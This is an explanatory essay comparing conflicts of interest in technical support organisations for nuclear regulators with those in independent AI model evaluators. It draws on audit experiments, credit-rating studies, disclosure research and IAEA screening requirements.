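# Conflicts of interest in technical support bodies for nuclear regulators and in independent AI evaluators

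## What these bodies do and how conflicts of interest arise

A technical support organisation (TSO) gives a nuclear regulator scientific and technical advice or services. An independent evaluator, also called a third-party evaluator, is an organisation outside an artificial intelligence (AI) company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Both supply technical judgements to people who cannot easily make them themselves, so the judgements are of little use if those people do not trust them. Both also tend to have ties to the companies whose work they judge. They may sell those companies other services, employ their former staff, or need their permission to get useful access for testing. Nuclear authorities have international requirements about such ties. AI evaluation is a much younger field, and its evaluators rely mostly on policies they wrote themselves and on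 a voluntary common standard, AEF-1.

### A reactor safety analysis

The power company that holds the licence for a nuclear plant, called the licensee, has prime responsibility for the plant's safety. When it wants to modify a reactor, its engineers write a safety analysis, a set of calculations and arguments meant to show that the modified reactor would stay within safe limits in normal operation and in a range of accidents. They submit it to the regulatory body, the public authority that licenses and inspects nuclear facilities and can order them to stop operating. If the regulator lacks specialists in a relevant subject, such as the behaviour of overheated fuel, it may ask a TSO to check the analysis.

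The steps are fairly standard and appear in *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, a 2018 reference work from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which issues nuclear safety standards. The regulator writes the terms of reference. The TSO makes a first estimate of the risks, chooses its methods, runs its own verification studies and calculations, cross-checks the results and reports its conclusions to the regulator alongside the licensee's position. The regulator then makes the decision and is solely responsible for it, however closely it follows the advice.

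In the United States, Canada and Japan, the TSO is a unit inside the regulator, so the two have no contract to negotiate. Elsewhere it is usually a separate institute with a framework agreement and task orders for particular jobs. In *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations as an Independent Layer of Defence-in-Depth*, Uršič, Prošek and Cizelj tabulated the IAEA's data on 17 TSOs as of 2015. Thirteen were external to the regulator. Nine had public funding, two had private funding and five had a mixture.

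### An AI model before release

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, a developer (a company that trains and releases advanced AI models), released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures how far AI models could help someone to misuse biology, tested the model before the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI gave the testers several versions of the model, switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions, and suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities. SecureBio kept control of the method, which combined knowledge tests, multi-step laboratory and programming tasks, and open-ended questioning by its own biologists.

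Under its published principles, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no payment for other tests, and it discloses the arrangement in each public report. It never accepts funding that depends on its results. The developer reads the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

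The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which the company published ahead of the release of its next flagship model in September 2026, describes an example. OpenAI had defined the critical level of cyberattack capability in its own Preparedness Framework, and it compared Astra with that definition in its own preparedness evaluation.

The basic difference between the two settings is the client. A TSO normally works for the regulator, while an AI evaluator usually works by agreement with the company it assesses. A licensee that dislikes a TSO's findings still has to satisfy the authority that asked for them, whereas a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can try another evaluator next time, or none. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025)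 as something member firms use "where appropriate" to complement the work of their internal teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that participation was voluntary, that only a few developers accounted for most of it, and that the contracts were typically confidential and written case by case.

There are exceptions in both fields. Slovenian law requires a licensee to attach an independent safety assessment to its application. The licensee chooses the TSO from an accredited list, signs the contract and controls the objectives, scope and schedule. Uršič and colleagues regard this arrangement as unique to Slovenia and concede that it might compromise the TSO's independence and credibility. The regulator still makes the decision and can order a further opinion if it has doubts. In AI, SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a tender to provide technical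 assistance under the European Union's AI Act, and its client for that work is the European Commission, a public authority.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie or second interest that could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. The definition does not depend on the outcome because an outsider can almost never see the judgement that an expert without the tie would have made. For example, SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol ends by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and looking forward to further engagement with AI companies, and a tester who hopes to be invited again has a second interest. The same report found that the model, once in limited release, refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. That finding is unfavourable to OpenAI, but it cannot prove that the testers softened nothing else.

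Conflicts of interest can be actual, potential or perceived. A conflict is actual when a person is making a judgement that their tie to an interested party could bias, as when an engineer reviews a safety analysis for the regulator while the licensee pays her for advice on the same analysis. It is potential when the tie exists but the judgement has not yet come up, as when her institute consults for a utility whose next application it will probably have to review. It is perceived when a reasonable outsider would suspect a biasing tie, even if the expert has none or the tie has no bearing on the work.

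In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The IAEA quotes a requirement under which an organisation that advises both the regulator and a licensee "on the same subject" has a "potential conflict of interest", which would be an actual conflict under the definitions above. The label matters less than the damage that even a perceived conflict does, because an accurate assessment is of no use to a public or regulator that discounts it.

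A conflict of interest is also different from error, incompetence and corruption. Honest errors can fall on either side of the truth, and a colleague who repeats the calculation has a fair chance of catching them. Bias from a conflict pushes findings in one direction, and the colleague may share it if the same contract pays both salaries. Incompetence is a lack of skill, but many experts with conflicts are highly skilled. Corruption is the knowing exchange of a favourable finding for some benefit. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing developed a sharp distinction between error and fraud. A conflict of interest can affect a review without either, for example when the reviewer reads a doubtful result generously or decides not to press a follow-up question.

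### The kinds of tie

Payment is the most obvious source of conflicts of interest. In Slovenia the licensee usually chooses a TSO by tender, which Uršič and colleagues say creates a "perception of commercial dependence". All three work at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute of about 1,100 people that is one of these TSOs. They argue that the institute gets its core funding from the national research agency, so it could do without any particular assessment, and that it discloses key elements of the contract in the assessment itself. They also mention that the nuclear power plant at Krško has co-financed some of the institute's applied research in recent years. The institute's finances may well support their argument, but they are vouching for their own employer. Many AI assessors have no comparable core funding. They are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund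 Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this leaves them vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

Ownership gives an assessor a stake in the industry even when the industry doesn't pay it for work. The Jožef Stefan Institute has run its own research reactor since 1966. It assesses safety cases for the regulator that oversees that reactor, so it has some reason to care how strict the regulator becomes. In AI, individuals typically hold the stake. According to Brundage and colleagues, many of the leading experts own shares in AI companies. Many of those companies are still private, so former employees who want to sell their shares may be unable to do so at short notice.

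An assessor may also do other work for the same company. The Jožef Stefan Institute sometimes assesses a safety case and also provides the utility with professional services on the same case. It relies on the autonomy of its departments to keep the two jobs apart, and its rules require different people to do them, but the institute as a whole still has the same customer for both. A larger version of this problem arose in AI in mid-September 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an embedded assessment by the consulting firm Accenture, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to that of its own staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported later that month that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in large companies, and that the two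 firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict.

Reviewing one's own earlier work creates a conflict even when no money changes hands, because people are often reluctant to find their own mistakes. In an example from the IAEA, an expert who has carried out an analysis for the regulator should not perform the confirmatory analysis for the licensee at the next stage, even with different tools. A similar conflict can arise in AI evaluation, where it is harder to spot. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which testing leads to fixes and the fixes lead to more testing before a release decision. If an evaluator recommended a fix in the first round, it is partly grading its own advice in the second.

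Personal ties and the prospect of future employment are hard to measure and can easily be underrated. At the Slovenian institute, around forty experts in two departments do most of the safety assessments, and their departments have helped assess every outage at the Krško plant since it began commercial operation in 1983. People who have worked around one plant for that long will know its engineers. The plant is presumably also one of the few other places where a specialist could work without leaving the field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent AI evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed personal ties of its own. According to NPR, it said that it worked out of a research centre shared with some AI company staff, and that some of the people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

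The last kind of tie is dependence on access. A TSO starts from documents that the licensee wrote, and a reviewer who knows a reactor only from the licensee's figures may come to share the licensee's view of it. Uršič and colleagues want a TSO to base its view of the safety case partly on information from sources other than the licensee and the regulator. Researchers at their institute develop and run their own models and computer codes, partly so that they can interpret a licensee's simulations for themselves. The TSO also has the regulator's backing, and a licensee that withholds data from the reviewer may delay its own licence.

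AI evaluators have no comparable authority behind them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it gets to use models without paying for all the computing power. It said in one report that this support and its work with unreleased models gave it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Refusing fees does not remove that incentive. NPR also described how the weaker position can affect a test. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the test of Astra, although at least 20 are often necessary according to AEF-1. SecureBio narrowed the scope of the test and in the end got four days. Such a short test may lead to errors rather than bias, but an evaluator with more bargaining power could have held out for more time.

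### Why both settings put up with such ties

Few people can do this work, and most of them learned it in the industry under review. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. He told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, and so have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimates that the whole field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Brundage and colleagues worry that banning everyone who owns shares in an AI company could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar an audit's leader from directly holding shares in the audited company and require disclosure from the rest of the team.

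Cost is a large part of the reason for the shortage in nuclear safety. A TSO must keep up research, specialised codes and trained staff between jobs, and the IAEA reports a common view that this upkeep takes as many resources as the support work. A country that wanted separate technical bodies for its regulator and its industry would pay for this upkeep twice. The agency accepts that states with new or very small nuclear programmes may find this difficult. Even in larger programmes, regulators and companies often rely on the same analytical tools because no equally reliable alternative exists. Sometimes a tie that could create a conflict of interest is also a source of expertise. For example, the research reactor that makes the Jožef Stefan Institute an operator also gives it practical experience that no other Slovenian TSO has.

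Scarcity is a convenient argument for people who already have commercial ties, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for AI evaluators. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. Some of them would have fewer commercial ties, but they would still need a developer's permission to test a model before its release.

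## What experiments and past failures show about paid assessors

Pollution audits are one of the few cases in which an outsider can tell whether an assessor's ties to a company have changed the findings, because someone else can measure the soot from the same factory chimney a week after the auditor does. Four economists used such repeat measurements to study auditors who depended on the companies they audited. Their experiment comes closer than most to measuring the bias directly.

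### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, take pollution readings and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

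The scheme's rules seemed fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

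The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them in the treatment group, and the other 240 stayed under the old system as a control group. Plants in the treatment group no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.

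Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but had no warning of the visits. The checks had no stated consequences in the first year, but in the second year the researchers tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

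Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at control plants, whose auditors did not expect them. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making up readings, and favoured figures just under the limit because very low ones were more likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

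The treatment cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some remained. For particulate matter, treatment auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band, while the repeat checks found 14% there. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported fewer plants as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement probably did not come from firms that were already more honest signing up for the treatment.

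About six months after the last audits, treatment plants were also polluting less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

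The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

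The experiment cannot show how much each part of the treatment contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them would be unlikely to work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central pool would not stop them from shopping for a lenient one. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant.

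Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. When it started, the pollution that treatment auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, and the control group showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change between the two years might explain part of the jump.

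Two years is also a short time to test such a reform, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who do the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

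Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved issuers roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in the bond market would not easily produce that pattern.

However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same two switches and found that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became better and timelier predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they became more informative. Both findings could be true, since fees from issuers may have paid for better analysis overall while S&P was still generous to the issuers that mattered most to its income.

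Charging investors may not remove the problem either, since investors have their own preferences about ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of their investor client. The lean was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A TSO might similarly lean towards the answer its regulator hopes to hear.

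Evidence from factory audits covers many more cases. Large brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may recheck the areas she highlighted last time and miss new problems.

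These effects are much weaker evidence than the Gujarat results. Nobody assigned the payer at random or repeated the audits to see which were right. The comparison is between audits of the same factory, and the auditing company's managers said in interviews that a factory's violation record did not determine who paid. Still, a factory might have paid for its audits when its conditions were better.

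Who paid the auditors was also only one of several influences on what they reported. Teams of men and women reported about 7% more violations than all-male teams, and seven additional training courses were associated with roughly one additional violation. Payment made a smaller difference than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands wanted to know about violations. In Gujarat the regulator had largely stopped using the audits, so few readers would have objected to a poor one.

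### Bias that the auditor does not notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) sets out moral seduction theory, which holds that people are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading without taking it knew what he was doing, but an auditor who would like to approve a client's accounts may examine unwelcome evidence closely and accept welcome evidence at once without noticing the difference. Each decision looks reasonable to her, and she would sincerely deny that the client's fees influenced her.

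Later experiments support part of this theory. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements when they were affiliated with an interested party. The affiliation biased both, and the bias persisted when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers conclude that the participants believed their own biased judgements. Participants who were only saying what suited their side should have stopped once accuracy was better rewarded.

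This result counts against trying to fix the problem with penalties and bonuses. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, goes further and argues that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot be truly independent. It opens with the collapse of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain whose auditors failed to detect manipulations that had overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. A jury found the auditors liable to investors.

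The Gujarat experiment is a partial reply, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But auditors there only had to record instrument readings. Financial auditing depends heavily on estimates, such as how many of a company's debtors will pay. According to James R. Martin's summary of *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, research shows that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgement. The three therefore doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much.

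### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. The assessor keeps the tie but tells readers about it, as SecureBio does when it states in its reports whether the developer paid. Disclosure is meant to help readers discount the findings by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. One participant estimated the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. In some rounds the adviser was paid more if the estimate was accurate, and in others if it was high. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates exaggerated more when the estimator knew about that incentive than when it stayed secret. Estimators generally did not discount the advice enough, so disclosure could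 leave them worse off.

The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally free to push her own interest. She may also exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount her advice. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers studied both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice.

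Other laboratory experiments had different results, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair. Knowing that a developer paid for an evaluation doesn't tell a reader whether or how much the payment affected it.

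In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Such competition works because the person who receives the advice also chooses the adviser. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants chose the auditors, and competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

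The coin-jar results probably apply best to members of the public who have no source other than the assessment. A regulator that learns of a reviewer's conflict of interest can replace the reviewer or order a second opinion, while estimators in the laboratory could only guess how much to subtract from the advice they received.

### The assessor's incentives in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how these safeguards affect an assessor who thinks only about money. Suppose the assessor earns $2 million a year from one company and expects to keep the work for another five years, a total of $10 million. The assessor has just found a serious defect in the company's product.

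If it reports the defect, there is a 40% chance that the company will hire someone else. The expected loss from an adverse report is the chance of losing the client times the future income:

40% × $10 million = $4 million

If the assessor hides the defect, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. Discovery would cost it $30 million in penalties and lost business with other clients. The expected loss from a false report is the chance of detection times the damage:

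5% × $30 million = $1.5 million

Hiding the defect is therefore cheaper by $2.5 million. Random assignment lowers the expected cost of an adverse report, because an outside authority picks the assessor and the company can't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The company still pays the assessor's bills and can dispute them, so suppose the chance of losing the income falls to 10% rather than zero. If the company instead pays into a common pool, which pays the assessor a fixed fee, suppose the chance falls to 2%.

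Repeat checks make false reports more likely to be detected. Suppose a separate team repeats one assessment in five and recognises every false report it checks. The chance that either the team or someone else discovers the defect is then 24%, up from 5% without the team.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected loss from an adverse report | Expected loss from a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |
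| Random assignment, company pays | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Random assignment and pooled payment | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Company chooses and pays, with repeat checks | $4.0 million | $7.2 million |
| All three safeguards | $0.2 million | $7.2 million |

Pooled payment without random assignment would do little, because the company could still choose a more lenient assessor next time. Repeat checks are enough on their own in this example, but only because the assessor loses so much money if a false report is discovered. If the authorities rarely punish anyone and discovery costs the assessor $10 million, the expected loss from a false report is only $2.4 million even with repeat checks, and hiding the defect once again costs less than reporting it.

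Consulting income can undo the other safeguards. Suppose the assessor also sells the company advice worth $5 million over the same five years, and there is a 40% chance that the company would cancel that contract after an adverse report. This adds $2 million to the expected loss from an adverse report in every row. Even with random assignment and pooled payment, the assessor would then expect to lose $2.2 million from an adverse report, more than the $1.5 million it would expect to lose from a false one.

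The best-known real case is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron before its collapse in the early 2000s. Tech Policy Press recounts that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. A single case can't show that an auditor without consulting fees would have acted differently, because it would still have wanted to keep the audit contract. American lawmakers nevertheless used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrict the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

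### Judgements without a clear right answer

Many questions in nuclear safety and AI evaluation are harder to check than a pollution reading. A TSO can use a different computer code to recalculate the fuel temperature in a particular accident, but it can't check in the same way whether the licensee chose the right accidents to analyse or left a wide enough safety margin. Another team with access to the same version of an AI model could repeat a count of how many dangerous requests the model refuses, but deciding whether that number is good enough for release requires judgement.

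In the invented example, this mostly weakens the repeat checks. If the checking team often disagrees with a false report but can prove it false only one time in ten, the chance of detection falls from 24% to about 7%, and the expected loss from a false report falls to about $2.1 million. Hiding the defect is then cheaper again if the company still chooses and pays the assessor. Random assignment and pooled payment still work, because the expected loss from an adverse report is only $0.2 million, whether or not anyone can prove who is right.

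This suggests that how assessors are chosen and paid matters more as their judgements become harder to check. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this, because the auditors there were reporting measurements rather than making judgements. The calculation also leaves out bias that an assessor doesn't notice. Removing the company's power over an assessor may weaken her wish to please it, but her sympathy for former colleagues would remain.

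Accuracy pay would be the hardest part of the Gujarat treatment to copy. It rewarded accuracy because the repeat reading was a good measure of the truth. When the second assessor has only another opinion, a bonus for agreement would reward the first for guessing that opinion. The two may also agree because they learned the same assumptions in the same industry.

Later events can sometimes show which assessor was right. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-era securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to provide much feedback of this kind.

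Random assignment also requires several qualified assessors and an authority that can impose the assignments. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Where assessors need a long time to learn about a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year. The AI fund that Tech Policy Press proposed would select and pay assessors centrally.

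## How nuclear regulators screen and control outside advice

A nuclear regulator usually chooses its own outside experts, so a licensee can't pick a lenient reviewer as the plants in Gujarat could. The regulator still has to find out whether an expert has ties to the licensee and whether the advice is sound. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published rules for both tasks, and they rely mainly on the judgement of the regulator's own staff.

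### What the IAEA requires

The basic rule is Requirement 20 of the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), also known as GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1). A regulator must obtain expert advice or services when its work requires them, but doing so "shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities".

TECDOC-1835, the IAEA's 2018 reference work on technical support organisations (TSOs), quotes the paragraphs under Requirement 20. Paragraph 4.19 covers the adviser's independence from the regulator. A regulator that sets up a dedicated support organisation must set clear limits on its control and direction of the work, and it needs a formal contract with any other outside supplier. Paragraph 4.20 covers the adviser's other interests: "Arrangements shall be made to ensure that there is no conflict of interest".

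Paragraph 4.21 allows the regulator to take advice from organisations "whose interests potentially conflict with those of the regulatory body" if it can't get the advice elsewhere. The regulator must monitor how the advice is sought, and the advice itself "shall be carefully assessed for conflicts of interest". In a small country where every specialist has worked for the only nuclear plant, this exception could easily become normal practice. How often it is used depends largely on how hard the regulator looks for other advisers first.

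IAEA safety requirements use the word "shall", and a country that falls short of one must take measures to reach the required level of safety. IAEA safety guides contain recommendations, which use the word "should". A recommendation describes an internationally supported way to meet a requirement, but a regulator may take equivalent measures instead. For example, a regulator must make arrangements against conflicts of interest, but checking that a supplier has a code of ethics is only a recommended way to do so.

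The IAEA's standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that it assists. Otherwise each state decides whether to adopt their requirements, although international conventions bind their parties to similar ones. The agency also assesses national regulators against the standards in its peer reviews.

The IAEA's recommendations on outside experts are in an appendix to *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12), a safety guide published in 2018. The appendix has the same status as the main text. GSG-12 replaced several older guides, including GSG-4, a 2013 guide devoted to the use of external experts. The appendix is less than half as long as GSG-4 and omits some of its useful details.

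### The screening procedure

A regulator first decides what outside help to buy. It may need help because an unexpected application arrives, because it lacks a particular kind of specialist or because it wants a second opinion. It may also outsource some complex or infrequent work permanently. In each case the IAEA recommends that the regulator set the objective, scope, schedule, level of expertise and deliverables. This also offers some protection against bias, because a supplier that wrote its own terms of reference could leave out the question most awkward for the licensee.

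The regulator then chooses a supplier, preferably by comparing several bids. It should confirm that the supplier's other activities will not bias the advice. Under GSG-12, a supplier should have no actual conflict of interest, and the regulator should discuss any potential or perceived conflict with everyone involved and manage it.

The supplier has to declare all three kinds of conflict. It should also discuss any staff changes that might affect its independence with the regulator before it makes them. The IAEA lists five situations in which a conflict may arise:

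- The expert or organisation has a financial tie to the nuclear industry, such as a shareholding or funding.
- It belongs to, or has close links with, an organisation that is responsible for promoting nuclear technology.
- There is a conflict of national or commercial interest.
- It is giving support on the same or closely related issues to a potential licensee, a designer or a vendor, at home or abroad.
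- It does research and development together with other interested parties.

The last item is new in GSG-12 and applies widely, since many TSOs keep up their skills through joint research. It would apply, for example, to the research at the Jožef Stefan Institute that the Krško plant has co-financed. The regulator should know about any tie on the list, but a tie does not disqualify a supplier.

GSG-4, the IAEA's older guide, was stricter about subcontractors than GSG-12. It recommended that the main supplier document the independence, reliability and competence of its subcontractors and of their subcontractors. The appendix to GSG-12 has no equivalent passage. Without such a recommendation, a firm with no ties of its own could hand the most difficult calculation to a consultancy that works for the licensee.

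A declaration reveals only what the supplier knows and is willing to admit, so the regulator should also examine the supplier's internal arrangements. The IAEA suggests checking whether the supplier has mechanisms to detect and avoid conflicts, such as a code of ethics and a suitable organisational structure. It also suggests checking whether the supplier keeps the units that work for the regulator separate, in both functions and staff, from units that do similar work for the industry. The regulator should closely monitor any links between these units.

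If the regulator can verify neither separation nor a code of ethics, it should seek an opinion from another supplier, and it should take legal advice if there is any doubt. Read literally, this means a supplier could pass with a code of ethics and no separation. A code of ethics is easy to write, so a cautious regulator would insist on both. Even then, the supplier as a whole would still have the licensee as a customer, as the Jožef Stefan Institute does.

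The contract, or another suitable document, should set out how the regulator will manage any conflict it has identified. It can also divide the work into stages so that the regulator sees results before the end. The regulator's staff should supervise the work without inappropriately influencing the outcome or letting anyone else do so. Staff influence is a risk because a supplier that depends on the regulator for future contracts may be tempted to give the answer the regulator wants.

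Reviewers often need to visit the plant or question the licensee's engineers. The IAEA recommends that the regulator approve such contacts and send a representative to supervise them. It says it is concerned that the licensee might mistake a reviewer's remark for an official demand, but supervision also makes it harder for the reviewer and the licensee to settle a disagreement privately. An earlier IAEA guide, GSG-4, allowed unsupervised contact if the formal arrangements defined its purpose and the regulator received timely information about it. It also recommended that suppliers of advice publish nothing about the work without the regulator's consent. GSG-12 omits both provisions from its appendix and leaves publication to each country's laws on access to information.

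When the work is finished, the regulator compares it with the original specification and decides whether and how to use it. It should also consider whether to hire the supplier again. To make these decisions, it needs more than the supplier's conclusion. Under GSG-4, the supplier had to write a detailed report on the basis of the work, its methods and its results. The shorter wording in GSG-12 calls for documentation that is accurate, relevant and sufficient for the regulator to judge the quality of the work.

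The last step is record-keeping. The regulator should be able to trace and audit the advice, including how differences of professional opinion were handled. The IAEA's TECDOC-1835 recommends that TSOs also record their experts' different contributions and any failure to reach a consensus. For example, an engineer's draft might call a safety margin unacceptable, while the final report calls it acceptable subject to further study. The change may have a good technical reason, but without the earlier draft nobody outside the TSO would know to ask about it.

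The IAEA describes its safety guides as international good practice. Such agreement among experts is weaker support than the Gujarat researchers had for their reforms, because it does not show how much bias a procedure removes.

### Why a regulator needs its own experts

The whole procedure depends on retained capability, the expertise that a regulator keeps in-house so that it can specify, understand and judge the advice it buys. The IAEA calls a regulator with this expertise an "intelligent customer", which GSG-4 defined as one with "a clear understanding and knowledge of the product or service being supplied". Under GSG-12, a regulator should have adequate competence in all its core and supporting functions and should not delegate responsibility for the core functions, such as licensing and inspection.

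A regulator that retains in-house capability may still be unable to do all the work itself. The IAEA expects outside experts to be at least as well qualified as the regulator's staff who do similar tasks, so the regulator will often be judging people who know more than its own staff about a narrow subject. Those staff need to know enough to ask why the supplier chose a particular method, what it assumed and how much the answer would change under other assumptions.

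The technical expertise of a regulator's own staff is a safeguard against conflicts of interest. Screening can exclude suppliers with obvious ties, but some bias will get through, especially when every available expert has worked in the industry. Paragraph 4.21 of GSR Part 1 makes the regulator responsible for finding that bias in the advice, which it can't do if nobody on its staff understands the analysis.

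Suppose a supplier reports that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay 40°C below their temperature limit in a particular accident. The result depends on the assumption that emergency cooling water would arrive within 30 seconds. A fuel specialist at the regulator might ask what would happen if the water took 40 seconds, and find that the margin disappears. A regulator without such a specialist would see a signed report, a satisfactory declaration of interests and a temperature below the limit. It could accept a biased judgement even after following every administrative step.

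The failure can begin much earlier, when the regulator decides what to ask. If nobody on its staff knows that the water's arrival time matters, the specification may not mention it. An unbiased supplier would probably raise the point anyway, but one that hopes to work for the licensee could answer only the question it was asked, without saying anything false.

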